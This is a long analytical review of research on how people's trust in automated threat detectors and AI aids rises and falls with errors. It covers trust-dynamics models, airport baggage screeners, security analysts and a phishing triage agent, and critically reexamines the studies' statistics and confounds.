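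It is tempting to conclude that the misses caused the lower trust, but the researchers did not decide at random who would experience one. The more secrets the agent disclosed, the more chances the detector had to miss one. If it misses each disclosure independently with a probability of 16%, the chance of at least one miss in n disclosures is

1 − 0.84ⁿ

which is 16% for one disclosure and 58% for five. People with a miss had therefore probably seen the agent give away more of their secrets, which is a good reason to trust it less even if the detector had caught every one. The comparison did not adjust for the number of disclosures.

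It was also exploratory. Trust was the only one of six measures to differ significantly, and a Bonferroni correction for six tests would raise its p-value to 0.07. The researchers replaced 11 participants whose detector missed a disclosure and never gave a correct alert. Those people may have had the most reason for distrust, so excluding them could have reduced the difference.

A miss can lower trust only if the user notices something has gone wrong. More than a third of the 150 people did not think the agent's messages contained anything sensitive, although the agent had disclosed a secret in every case. People with a miss were about as likely to notice sensitive content as those without one. But the question covered all the messages together, so the answers can't show whether people noticed the specific disclosure that the detector missed.

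## How trust falls and recovers over a series of trials

Some researchers ask people to rate their trust after every trial, because a single rating at the end of an experiment can't show whether trust was rising, falling or steady. Two people may both finish at 70 out of 100, even though one person's trust had fallen and the other's had slowly risen.

Lee and Moray (1992) tracked trust over a series of trials with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Trust rose slightly while a pump worked and fell sharply when it failed on trials 26 and 40. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) examined what happens when errors are more common. 75 people studied 150 pictures and then took 40 memory tests with an automated aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. In each test, participants chose which of two pictures they had seen before, read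 the aid's recommendation and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100.

| First answer | Aid | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

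An error lowered trust nearly three times as much as a correct recommendation raised it. The size of these changes did not differ significantly between the three groups, but trust after the last trial averaged 57 in the group with the least reliable aid, 74 in the middle group and 82 in the group with the most reliable aid. Yang and colleagues conclude that a less reliable aid ends up with less trust because it lowers trust more often.

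The size of each change in trust must depend on more than whether the aid was right, such as how high trust already is or how much the person has seen. The 90% aid gave eight more correct recommendations than the 70% aid and made eight fewer errors. If every success added about 1.6 points and every error removed about 4.3, the two groups would have finished 47 points apart, but the gap was only 25.

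The two questionnaires that participants completed afterwards showed much less of this. Trust in the 70% and 80% aids differed by only about three points on the questionnaires, compared with 17 points on the scale that participants used after every trial.

### Trust as a running tally

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a model in which the changes shrink as experience accumulates. It represents a person's trust as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers, α and β. Roughly, α measures good experience with the detector and β bad experience. The predicted trust rating is the average of the distribution:

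trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a fixed amount, w_s, to α, and each failure adds a fixed amount, w_f, to β. The starting values of α and β represent the person's initial expectations. If both starting values and both weights are 1, the model reduces to Laplace's rule of succession.

Suppose a user starts with α = 3 and β = 2, so her trust is 60%, and gives a failure three times the weight of a success (w_s = 1 and w_f = 3).

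| Trial | Detector | α | β | Trust | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 3 | 2 | 60.0% | |
| 1 | Right | 4 | 2 | 66.7% | +6.7 |
| 2 | Right | 5 | 2 | 71.4% | +4.8 |
| 3 | Right | 6 | 2 | 75.0% | +3.6 |
| 4 | Wrong | 6 | 5 | 54.5% | −20.5 |
| 5 | Right | 7 | 5 | 58.3% | +3.8 |
| 6–13 | Right each time | 15 | 5 | 75.0% | +16.7 in total |
| 14 | Wrong | 15 | 8 | 65.2% | −9.8 |

The first failure more than cancels three successes, and she needs nine more successes to return to 75%. Her trust is also at 75% when the second failure occurs, but this failure lowers it by less than half as much as the first did, because α and β are now larger. Each success also raises her trust by less, so she again needs nine successes to return to 75%.

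If the detector has a constant reliability r, her trust eventually settles at

r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

Her trust in a detector that is right 90% of the time would settle at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. If her rating is meant to estimate reliability, she will underestimate this detector however long she uses it. Her trust would settle at 90% only if she gave successes and failures equal weight.

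Guo and Yang weighted failures and successes unequally because earlier studies had found that failures affect trust more. But a failure can have a larger effect even when the weights are equal. In the model, a failure lowers trust in proportion to its current level, while a success raises it in proportion to its distance from 100%. At a trust level of 70% with equal weights, a failure changes trust 2.3 times as much as a success. Participants in the memory experiment ended with an average trust of about 71, and errors changed their trust about 2.7 times as much as successes did. Much of this imbalance could reflect how high their trust was.

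Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people from an earlier drone experiment in which the detectors were right 70% to 90% of the time. The model used each person's trust ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that. Its predictions of the other ratings had a typical error of 7.2 points out of 100, compared with 10.1 and 13.9 for two older models. The researchers did not compare it with the simplest prediction, that trust stays where the person last reported it. That prediction might be fairly accurate, since most people's trust settled over the trials.

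The model's prediction depends only on the number of successes and failures, not their order, so it can't explain why a severe error might damage trust more when it comes last. It also assumes that the detector's reliability never changes. A user who followed the model would be slow to react to a failing sensor, because a success from months ago would count as much as one from this morning.

### Bayesian updaters, oscillators and disbelievers

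The model did not fit everyone. Some of the 39 people's reported trust swung up and down, and four people almost always reported very low trust. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, looked for the same patterns among 130 people using less reliable detectors. Participants did the drone surveillance task for 100 trials with a detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time, depending on the group. After each trial, they learned whether the detector had been right and then rated their trust. The detector settings match those in Schuler's experiment with 125 students, so the two analyses probably share many participants.

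Chung and Yang grouped people by how much they trusted the detector on average and how far their ratings differed from the model's predictions. They used k-means clustering, an algorithm that divides data into groups of similar cases.

| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Typical trust | 57% | 12% | 38% |
| Typical error of the model (points) | 5.7 | 6.4 | 24.3 |
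| Followed the detector without checking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Checked the photographs | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Total score (of 1,500) | 1,082 | 963 | 1,087 |

All three patterns appeared at every reliability level, and their proportions did not differ significantly between levels. This is limited confirmation of the earlier study, because k-means will divide almost any data into groups and both studies used the same two measures.

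"Bayesian" here means that the model fits a person's ratings and the ratings are not very low, whether or not the person reasons well. With the Bayesian group's average weights (2.21 for a success and 1.88 for a failure), trust in a detector that is right 66% of the time would settle at about 70%, which is close to the truth. Disbelievers' average weights were 0.43 and 6.48, so their trust would settle at about 11%. For oscillators, both weights were close to zero, so the model predicted an almost flat line and treated their swings as noise. Some may have reacted strongly to each verdict, and others may have moved the slider carelessly.

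Disbelievers scored about 120 points lower than Bayesian decision makers because they left the steering screen so often to check the photographs, and they were not significantly better at detecting threats. Oscillators followed the detector about as often as Bayesian decision makers and scored about the same, so their unstable ratings had little effect on what they did.

Before the task, participants had completed questionnaires on 28 personal characteristics. Seven differed significantly between the groups:

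- masculinity, which here means a belief in separate roles for men and women
- positive affect, or a cheerful and energetic mood
- extraversion
- neuroticism
- intellect, or wide interests and imagination
- performance expectancy, the belief that automated systems improve one's work
- high expectations, the belief that automation is nearly perfect.

Oscillators had the highest averages on all of these except neuroticism, on which disbelievers scored highest. Disbelievers also expected the least of automation. With 28 tests at the 5% level, one or two differences would be significant by chance, so finding seven suggests that some are real. But none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction, and there were only 14 oscillators. A general tendency to trust machines, which seems the most obvious explanation for the differences between groups, did not differ significantly among them.

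### A classifier that is right 70% of the time

Chung and Yang used the seven traits to predict, before a person used a detector, which pattern that person would show. They trained a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions about their scores, on 80% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They report an accuracy of 70.0%. Calling everyone Bayesian, without using the traits, would also have been right for 70.0% of people (91 of 130).

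The tree could still be more useful than that guess, which would never identify a disbeliever or an oscillator. Chung and Yang report that the tree identified 88% of disbelievers and all of the oscillators. However, a test on 26 people can't produce an accuracy of 70.0%, because 18 correct answers make 69.2% and 19 make 73.1%. The figures fit the whole sample. If the tree correctly classified 22 of the 25 disbelievers, all 14 oscillators and 55 of the 91 Bayesian decision makers, it classified 91 of 130 people correctly, which is 70.0%.

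If that is how the researchers calculated the figures, the tree was tested mostly on people whose data had also been used to train it, and it would probably be less accurate for new people. It would also have misclassified 36 Bayesian decision makers, so about half of the people it singled out would have been ordinary users. That error rate might be acceptable for offering extra training, but not for hiring baggage screeners.

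### Do people expect machines to be perfect?

A popular explanation for lasting drops in trust is that people expect machines to be perfect, so they see a machine's mistake as a sign that something is wrong with it, even though they would consider a human adviser's mistake normal. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students considered an automated aid trustworthy at first but distrusted even reliable aids after seeing them make errors. Telling students why the aid might make mistakes prevented this distrust, but it also raised trust in the aid even when that trust was unwarranted.

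Researchers call this expectation the perfect automation schema. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a 2019 paper that developed a questionnaire on attitudes to automation, the schema has two parts that hardly correlate: high expectations of how well automation performs, and the all-or-none belief that a machine either works perfectly or doesn't work at all. In an earlier study, only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust fell after errors.

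High expectations can't explain why some participants in the drone task were disbelievers, because that group had the lowest expectations of the three. Few participants can have expected near-perfection, since even the oscillators averaged only 2.1 out of 5 on the scale measuring that expectation. The three groups did not differ significantly in the all-or-none belief.

A direct test of the perfection account needs human advisers for comparison. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023), in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, ran such a test online with a simulated medical X-ray task. They told participants that the support came from an AI, a human expert or a human novice. The support was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again. If people expect perfection only from machines, trust in the AI should have started highest, fallen most and recovered least.

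People instead trusted the expert adviser most, then the AI, then the novice. Trust fell and recovered for all three, and people were about equally forgiving of each. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) had already found that people trusted human support more than AI or conventional decision-support systems, in three experiments on loans, X-rays and industrial processes.

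This is good evidence that people do not hold AI to a uniquely high standard. Expectations may still matter, since people may expect a great deal of human experts too. People may also expect less now than they did in the 2003 studies, after twenty years of using fallible software.

### Errors on cases that people find easy

Another explanation, which extends Madhavan and colleagues' (2006) point about easily spotted misses, is that errors of any kind may damage trust most when the case is easy for the user. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) tested how such errors affect people's impressions of a text classifier that was right 73% of the time. On average, people estimated its accuracy at 66% when its mistakes were on easy sentences and 78% when they were on sentences that were impossible to classify. The paper suggests that obvious mistakes come to mind more easily when people form an opinion.

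The memory experiment showed the same pattern, but less clearly. Trust fell by 5.0 points when the aid misled someone who had been right at first, and by 4.2 when the person had been wrong at first. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07).

An obvious error can be a reasonable warning sign if whatever is easy for people is also easy for the detector. But losing trust in a detector because of obvious errors can also be a mistake, since it may be much more useful than an equally accurate detector that doesn't make them. Suppose half of the cases are easy and half are hard, and a user working alone is right on 95% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. The first detector is right on 60% of easy cases and all hard ones, and the second is right on all easy cases and 60% of hard ones, so both are right 80% of the time overall. If the user can tell which cases are easy, she can ignore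 the first detector on those and follow it on the rest, and be right 97.5% of the time. With the second, she can't do better than 80%.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured people's willingness to use an AI tool rather than their impressions of it. The 577 US participants watched the tool attempt to draw ten diagrams. It made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones. The difference was not significant.

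The two studies may not conflict. Before the bidding, Anthis and colleagues showed participants a summary that included the percentage of errors, so an obvious mistake was less likely to distort their estimate of accuracy. If this explains the different results, a running count of errors might keep users from losing too much trust in a threat detector over a few obvious mistakes.

### Having followed the bad advice

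People also lose more trust when an error hurts them. In the memory experiment, some people gave the right answer first and then received a wrong recommendation. Those who switched to the wrong answer lowered their trust by 5.0 points, and those who kept their answer lowered it by 3.7 (p = 0.01). Yang and colleagues call this outcome bias, because the aid made the same mistake in both cases and the person decided whether to follow it.

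People who followed bad advice may have lost more trust for a less irrational reason. People presumably follow bad advice more often when they trust the aid more, and in the Beta model a failure reduces trust more when trust is high. Those who followed the advice would therefore lose more trust even if they cared only about accuracy. Comparing people who had the same level of trust just before the error would test this explanation.

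Having to correct a detector's mistakes may also lower trust in it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) asked people to review a simulated system that drew boxes around objects in images. People who had to correct the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate than people who only marked its answers right or wrong. Everyone thought the system was getting worse, although its accuracy never changed.

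In two similar experiments with a text classifier, people thought the system was improving, although its accuracy was also constant. Honeycutt and colleagues point out that deciding which words matter most in a text is partly a matter of opinion, whereas an object is either in the box or not. Another possible explanation comes from the Beta model, in which trust falls if it starts above its long-run level and rises if it starts below. People may have expected more from the object detector at the start.

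### Why trust may hardly move

Some people's trust barely falls after an error, partly because they start with firm expectations. In the drone task, the Bayesian decision makers' starting values averaged 232 for α and 128 for β. For a person with these values, one failure would lower trust by only about a third of a point, and all 100 trials together would affect her trust less than her initial expectations would. A few people who hardly moved the slider may have inflated these averages, but firm expectations would slow changes in anyone's trust.

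Users may also never find out about an error, as with many phishing emails that a detector misses. A user who trusts a detector may stop checking it and so miss the errors that would have lowered her trust. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this insufficient checking, which researchers call complacency. Suppose the user in the worked example notices only half of a 90% reliable detector's errors and counts the rest as successes. Her trust will settle at 86% instead of 75%. That is closer to the detector's true reliability, but only because missing some errors partly offsets the extra weight she gives to the ones she notices.

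A gradual decline is particularly hard to notice. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* (2026) examines data from 60 people whose aids lost 0, 5 or 10 percentage points of reliability without warning. Even someone who counted every error would struggle to detect the 5-point loss. An aid that falls from 90% to 85% reliability makes about 15 errors in 100 trials instead of 10, but an aid that stays at 90% has a 7% chance of making at least 15. If reliability falls from 75% to 70%, the expected number of errors rises from 25 to 30, but an aid that stays at 75% has about a 15% chance of making at least 30.

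### Lower trust without less use

People may also keep using a detector after their trust in it falls, because checking takes effort. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) notes that people often rely on flawed automation to save their attention for other tasks. The bids for the diagram tool show how weakly use can respond to errors. People who saw one, three and five errors in ten attempts bid 27, 24 and 21 cents on average. If they had expected the same success rates to continue and cared only about the average payoff, they would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. But participants wrote their own instructions for the tool, so they may have thought that success depended partly on their skill.

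*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI advice and concludes that people who report less trust often do not reduce their reliance to match. The evidence that this happens often is thin, because only one of the six studies, by Klingbeil and others (2024), both introduced AI errors and measured reliance afterwards. In that study, reliance fell less than trust ratings did. Another, by Fahnenstich and others (2024), found that greater risk affected stated trust more than it affected reliance, but the researchers did not deliberately introduce AI errors.

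Users whose trust ratings fall after an error may still be well calibrated if they keep responding to alarms as before. If the cost rule sets a threshold of 50% for acting on an alarm, an error that lowers a user's estimate of the alarm's accuracy from 90% to 75% should change her trust rating but not her response. Fike and colleagues rightly ask for studies that follow people over repeated trials, but researchers also need to determine when participants should have changed their responses.

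*Adjust for Trust* (2025) found a much closer link between trust and behaviour. It grouped people's decisions by the trust level they had last reported. At higher levels, people more often relied on an AI's advice when they should not have (correlations of 0.50 to 0.78). At lower levels, they more often rejected advice they should have taken (−0.90 to −0.74). Averaging within each trust level removes much of the variation, so these correlations look stronger than they would for individual decisions. They also combine decisions by different people, so they could partly reflect trusting people relying on AI more than suspicious people do, even if nobody's reliance changes when their own trust falls.

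In the X-ray experiment, by contrast, the same people worked through all three phases, and their reliance on the detector fell and recovered along with their trust ratings. A person's reliance can therefore follow their trust, at least when a detector's performance clearly gets worse and then improves.

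## Airport screeners and network analysts at work

Most participants in these experiments were students or people recruited online, and few had used a threat detector at work. Professionals are better at the task, so they should notice more of a detector's mistakes and need its help less. Studies of airport baggage screeners and of analysts who sort alerts about network attacks show how far the earlier findings apply to professionals.

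### Screeners and students with the same aid

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019) compared 30 certified screeners with 30 students. The screeners had an average of 16 months of experience and at most three years. Each participant searched 265 grey X-ray images for a gun or a knife, and half of the images contained one.

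Half of each group had an automated aid, which they could switch off. It was right on 75% of images and flagged every bag that held a weapon. Sometimes it also flagged a harmless bag, or drew its frame around the wrong object in a bag that did hold a weapon, an error called a miscue. Participants knew only that the aid might sometimes fail.

| | Screeners | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Trust rating (1–7) | 4.27 | 3.95 |
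| Compliance | 76% | 58% |
| Reliance | 96% | 88% |
| Sensitivity (d′) without the aid | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| Sensitivity (d′) with the aid | 2.33 | 1.49 |

Screeners' and students' trust ratings did not differ significantly, but screeners complied with the aid more (by 1.6 standard deviations) and relied on it more (by 1.3). Only 15 people in each group had the aid, and the behavioural figures exclude three screeners who kept it switched off. Groups this small can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so the screeners' trust could have been moderately higher or lower than the students'. The difference in trust implied by the reported test result is also more than twice the difference between the reported averages, although neither would be significant.

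Chavaillaz and colleagues had expected the students to follow the aid more than the screeners, but the screeners followed it more. They suggest this was because the screeners could better judge how reliable it was. But both measures count every decision that matches the aid, even if the person ignored it, so a skilled screener will score higher simply by being right.

The groups without the aid show how large this effect could be. From their average sensitivity and criterion, unaided screeners found about 76% of weapons and rejected 6% of harmless bags, while unaided students found 48% and rejected 11%. If the aid's errors were half false alarms and half miscues, 80% of the bags it flagged held a weapon. People who ignored it would then have "complied" with this share of its alarms:

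screeners: 0.8 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 0.06 ≈ 62%

students: 0.8 × 0.48 + 0.2 × 0.11 ≈ 41%

That gap of 21 points is slightly larger than the measured gap of 18. If both groups had ignored the aid, their "reliance" would still have been 94% for the screeners and 89% for the students, close to the measured 96% and 88%. The screeners' higher figures are therefore poor evidence that they depended on the aid more. Compared with these baselines, the aid changed the students' responses at least as much as the screeners'.

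The students' sensitivity also rose significantly with the aid and the screeners' did not, though the difference between the two effects was not quite significant (p = 0.06). Even so, the students should have followed the aid more. If they had rejected every flagged bag and passed the rest, they would have been right on about 88% of images instead of about 76%. The screeners were already right on about 88%.

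*AI Knows Best?* (2025) found a similar pattern in tutoring. Novices followed an AI's suggestions more than experienced tutors did, which made the novices more accurate overall but worse at rejecting bad suggestions. The experienced tutors sometimes rejected good ones.

In the baggage study, students who rated the aid as more trustworthy also complied with it more (a correlation of 0.56), while the screeners' ratings were almost unrelated to their compliance (−0.06). This doesn't establish that trust guides novices but not experts, because with 15 students and 12 screeners the two correlations do not differ significantly (p ≈ 0.12). The screeners' true correlation could be as high as about 0.5. The screeners were also almost 20 years older on average, so age as well as experience could explain any difference between the groups.

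Professionals do ignore alarms that are usually false. Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger (2020), in *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance*, tested 122 airport screeners with simulated explosives detectors of varying quality. When only 30% of alarms were right, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms for bombs that were hard to see, a strong cry-wolf effect. This is a serious mistake, because under the cost rule an alarm with a 30% chance of being right justifies a search whenever a missed bomb is more than 2.3 times as bad as a needless search.

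### A box in the wrong place

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested how miscues affect professional screeners. They recruited 112 screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. The screeners took part during working hours, searching 534 realistic colour images for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated explosives detector drew a red frame around anything that might be a bomb, and the screeners had 15 seconds to decide on each bag.

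The three versions of the detector each correctly framed 48 of the 64 bombs and drew 32 wrong frames, but they drew the wrong frames on different bags.

| | False alarms only | Miscues only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong frames on harmless bags | 32 | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong frames on bags with a gun or knife | 0 | 32 | 16 |
| Flagged bags that held any banned item | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Trust rating (1–7) | 2.86 | 3.02 | 3.04 |

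Screeners using either version that made miscues missed about eight percentage points more of the knives. Detection of guns, which are easier to recognise, fell less, and screeners detected bombs about equally well with all three versions (90% to 93%).

In the miscue-only version, half of the knives were in bags with a wrong frame. If the frames did no harm in the other bags, the screeners' miss rate for knives must have been about 16 percentage points higher in the bags with miscues. Probably the frame attracts the screener's attention, and the screener sees that the object inside it isn't a bomb and passes the bag without searching the rest properly. Huegli and colleagues did not track eye movements, so they could not confirm this. Response times did not differ between the versions.

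Screeners usually recognised that a wrongly framed object was harmless, so they were not following the frames blindly, but they concluded too readily that the whole bag was safe. In the miscue-only version, every flagged bag held a banned item, so a screener who sent all of them for a search would have found every gun and knife that the frames had drawn attention away from. This version gave better information about which bags to open than the version with only false alarms, but screeners did worse with it.

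The usual accuracy figures would not reveal the problem, because all three versions, as bomb detectors, had the same hit rate (75%), false-alarm rate (7%), positive predictive value (60%) and reliability (91%). The four standard outcomes have no separate category for a miscue, which counts as a false alarm if the detector is meant to find bombs and as a hit if it is meant to find anything banned. Anyone choosing a detector that marks locations therefore needs to know how often it marks the wrong location, and how often people then miss what it didn't mark.

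Trust ratings would not have revealed the problem either, because they were low for all versions and did not differ significantly between them. Screeners in the 2019 study rated their aid higher, at 4.27 on the same questionnaire, although it was right only 75% of the time. Huegli and colleagues think the explosives detector earned less trust because it missed a quarter of the bombs, whereas the 2019 aid flagged every weapon. The explosives detector's 91% reliability also overstates how well it detected bombs, because only 12% of the bags held one.

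Miscues have harmed detection more in other studies. Goh, Wiegmann and Madhavan (2005) found that students looking for knives in grey X-ray images missed most of them when the aid marked the wrong place. Screeners may resist miscues better than students, but colour also makes banned items easier to see, so comparing the two experiments can't show whether skill or image quality explains the difference.

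Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every flagged bag to a second search, even if the screener thinks the alarm is false. At a false-alarm rate of 7%, this would mean about 700 extra searches for every 10,000 harmless bags. It would protect against miscues only if someone opens the bag, because the second search can instead be a chemical test for traces of explosives, which would not find a knife.

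### When more of the alarms are false

Network analysts handle far more false alarms than these screeners did. Intrusion detection systems watch a network for signs of an attack, and *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) cites estimates that up to 99% of their alarms are false. The experiment tested how the false alarm rate, meaning the share of alarms that are false, affects the people who sort the alarms.

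The participants were 52 volunteers recruited at a US university, mostly through computing courses and mailing lists, so they resembled new analysts more than experienced ones. Each alarm flagged logins to one account from two distant cities, too close together in time for the user to have travelled between them. This could mean a stolen password or a user connecting through a remote server. Participants could consult a guide and either passed the alarm to a senior analyst or dismissed it. They did not know how reliable the system was and got no feedback in the main task.

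| | 50% of alarms false | 86% of alarms false |
|---|---|---|
| True and false alarms shown | 25 and 25 | 7 and 43 |
| True alarms passed on (median) | 83% | 86% |
| Precision (median) | 80% | 33% |
| Decisions that were right (median) | 74% | 76% |
| Time for the whole task (median) | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Precision is the share of the alarms passed on that were true, which amounts to the participant's own positive predictive value. It was much lower in the group with more false alarms. But it would have fallen even if the two groups had behaved identically. The medians for the first group imply that a typical participant passed on 83% of true alarms and about 21% of false ones. Someone who did exactly the same with 7 true alarms and 43 false ones would have a precision of

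(7 × 0.83) / (7 × 0.83 + 43 × 0.21) ≈ 39%

The second group's median was 33% and its average was 42%, so the change in the mix of alarms explains nearly all of the drop. The groups made about the same share of correct decisions and did not differ significantly in how many true alarms they caught. The experiment didn't measure trust, but its results give little sign that people stopped taking the alarms seriously. One participant in the second group even reported escalating many doubtful alarms to avoid missing a threat.

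The second group may also have taken longer because more of its alarms were false. Participants spent an average of 15.6 seconds per alarm in the first group and 21.4 in the second. If people in both groups took about 8 seconds to judge a true alarm and about 24 to judge a false one, perhaps because they had to look for an innocent explanation, the averages would differ this much without anyone becoming more suspicious. Separate times for true and false alarms would settle this. Whatever the cause, the higher share of false alarms raised the second group's time per alarm by nearly 40%, which matters to an analyst with a long queue.

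### Professional analysts and an AI's all-clears

In a larger experiment, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) recruited 167 professional security analysts to test an AI agent that sorts emails reported as phishing. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. Each analyst classified 25 emails, five of them malicious. One group worked without the agent. Another saw its verdicts and reasons, and learned that 80% of its "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right.

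The agent had made no mistakes on the emails in the study, so Bono created some by reversing verdicts and supplying plausible reasons. Each analyst's queue contained one false alarm and one miss.

| | Without the agent | With its verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Caught a threat that the agent flagged | 82% | 88% |
| Rejected a harmless email that the agent flagged | 48% | 54% |
| Passed a harmless email that the agent cleared | 65% | 86% |
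| Missed a threat that the agent cleared | 17% | 46% |

The agent's alarms did not significantly change the analysts' decisions, but its all-clears did. Analysts who saw an all-clear passed more harmless emails and missed more than twice as many of the threats the agent wrongly cleared. These results come from professionals' measured behaviour and fit the earlier evidence that a missed phishing email is hard to notice.

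The extra misses do not prove that the analysts trusted the all-clears too much. Analysts earned four points for each malicious email they identified and one for each harmless email they passed. When they saw the verdicts on the 20 cleared emails, they gained about four points on the 19 harmless ones (19 × 0.21) and lost about 1.2 on the one threat (4 × 0.29). The all-clears would do more harm than good only if missing a threat were more than about 14 times as bad as a false alarm, as it could easily be in a real company.

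At these rates, the professionals would average about 29 points over the whole queue without the agent and 33 with it. They would have scored 35 by copying all of the agent's verdicts. By the experiment's scoring, then, they gave the agent too little weight, even though they missed nearly half of the threats it wrongly cleared.

The order of the emails may also have contributed to the misses. Analysts with the agent saw the five flagged emails first, then 20 cleared ones that included only one threat, and people tend to overlook rare threats. The control group saw its emails in random order. A third group saw the agent's order without its verdicts, so comparing it with the agent group would separate the effect of the order from the effect of the verdicts. However, Bono's breakdown of errors leaves out the third group.

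Microsoft's product closes the emails that the agent clears, so no analyst sees them. Bono defends this policy by arguing that analysts mostly agree with the agent's all-clears. But analysts caught 54% of the threats that the agent had wrongly cleared. Based on the table, they would catch about 81% of all threats if they reviewed every email, and 70% if they reviewed only the flagged ones. The policy spares analysts 20 of the 25 emails, but whether that justifies the extra misses depends on how much harm a missed threat does.

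### Explanations and graded alarms

Explanations might help analysts who accept wrong all-clears to see the mistake. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested this with 57 people who had some experience of AI. The participants reviewed 20 verdicts, 14 of them correct, about possible attacks on drones' communications. Some saw only the verdict, some could explore the evidence on a dashboard, and others could ask a chatbot about it.

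Without explanations, people agreed with 74% of the verdicts and were right on 62% of alerts. With the dashboard, they agreed with 86% and were right on 74%. With the chatbot, they agreed with 89% and were right on 71%. If they had accepted every verdict, they would have been right on 70%. If each answer either accepted or rejected the verdict, these averages imply the following.

| | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
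|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts accepted (of 14) | 10.6 | 13.0 | 13.0 |
| Wrong verdicts accepted (of 6) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.8 |

Most of the added agreement was therefore with correct verdicts. However, Nguyen and colleagues emphasise that when people had first judged a case correctly and the detector was wrong, they kept to their answer 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the chatbot. Explanations seem to have led people to abandon correct judgements, although these percentages must be based on few cases. Trust ratings for the dashboard and the chatbot were almost identical (4.20 and 4.23), despite the gap between 29% and 11%.

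Analysts and students may respond differently to explanations. Rajhans (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, had 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students sort simulated alerts with four kinds of explanation. Accuracy ranged from 65% with a confidence display alone to 82% when people could also open a written reason. Students sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically, while several analysts were wary of them. Each person judged only four alerts per format, so these results need testing in larger studies. The study's "trust calibration" score measures only how much people trust the AI.

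In *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, Zhou (2026) varied a detector's accuracy and alarm messages in a simulated subway checkpoint. The 18 participants, all graduate students, were split evenly among detectors that were right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, and they knew their detector's accuracy. When the detector said only "danger" or "safe", participants were more sensitive than the detector alone at every accuracy level. When the 90% detector also gave the less certain messages "warning" and "possible safe", participants' sensitivity fell to 1.87, well below the detector's own 2.56.

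Extra information should not make a careful user perform worse, so the graded messages may have confused people or led them to overrule a detector that was better than they were. There were only six people at each level, so the result needs repeating. The trust results are weaker still, because only one of 15 comparisons between alarm formats was significant, and that one could easily be chance.

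### What analysts fear and what researchers propose

Interviews suggest that many analysts now worry about the errors Bono measured. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations who work in security operations centres, the teams that watch for cyberattacks. Conventional tools had overwhelmed these teams with false alarms. With large language models, they mainly feared that colleagues would rely on a wrong all-clear and miss an attack.

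Most participants wanted the models to err towards false alarms and have people make the final check. That is sensible as long as people keep checking, but one manager expected them to skip a review once, find that nothing went wrong, and skip it again. A few admitted they did not always verify a model's output. These are opinions and recollections, and Thurner and colleagues separate what people had experienced from what they expected.

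Analysts may so far be delegating less than they fear. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) summarises a study of 3,090 questions that 45 analysts asked language models over ten months. The analysts mostly wanted help with writing and with interpreting technical data, and made the decisions themselves.

Early mistakes may put analysts off a tool for a long time. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences*, Malamas and Koutras (2026) report that people who received misleading advice early in a simulated alert task kept checking and overruling the AI even after it improved, while others came to accept its advice almost automatically. This would conflict with the finding that a late error harms trust more. But Malamas and Koutras also state that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order. If so, an early error can't explain why the two groups differed, and those who accepted the advice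 may have been more trusting from the start.

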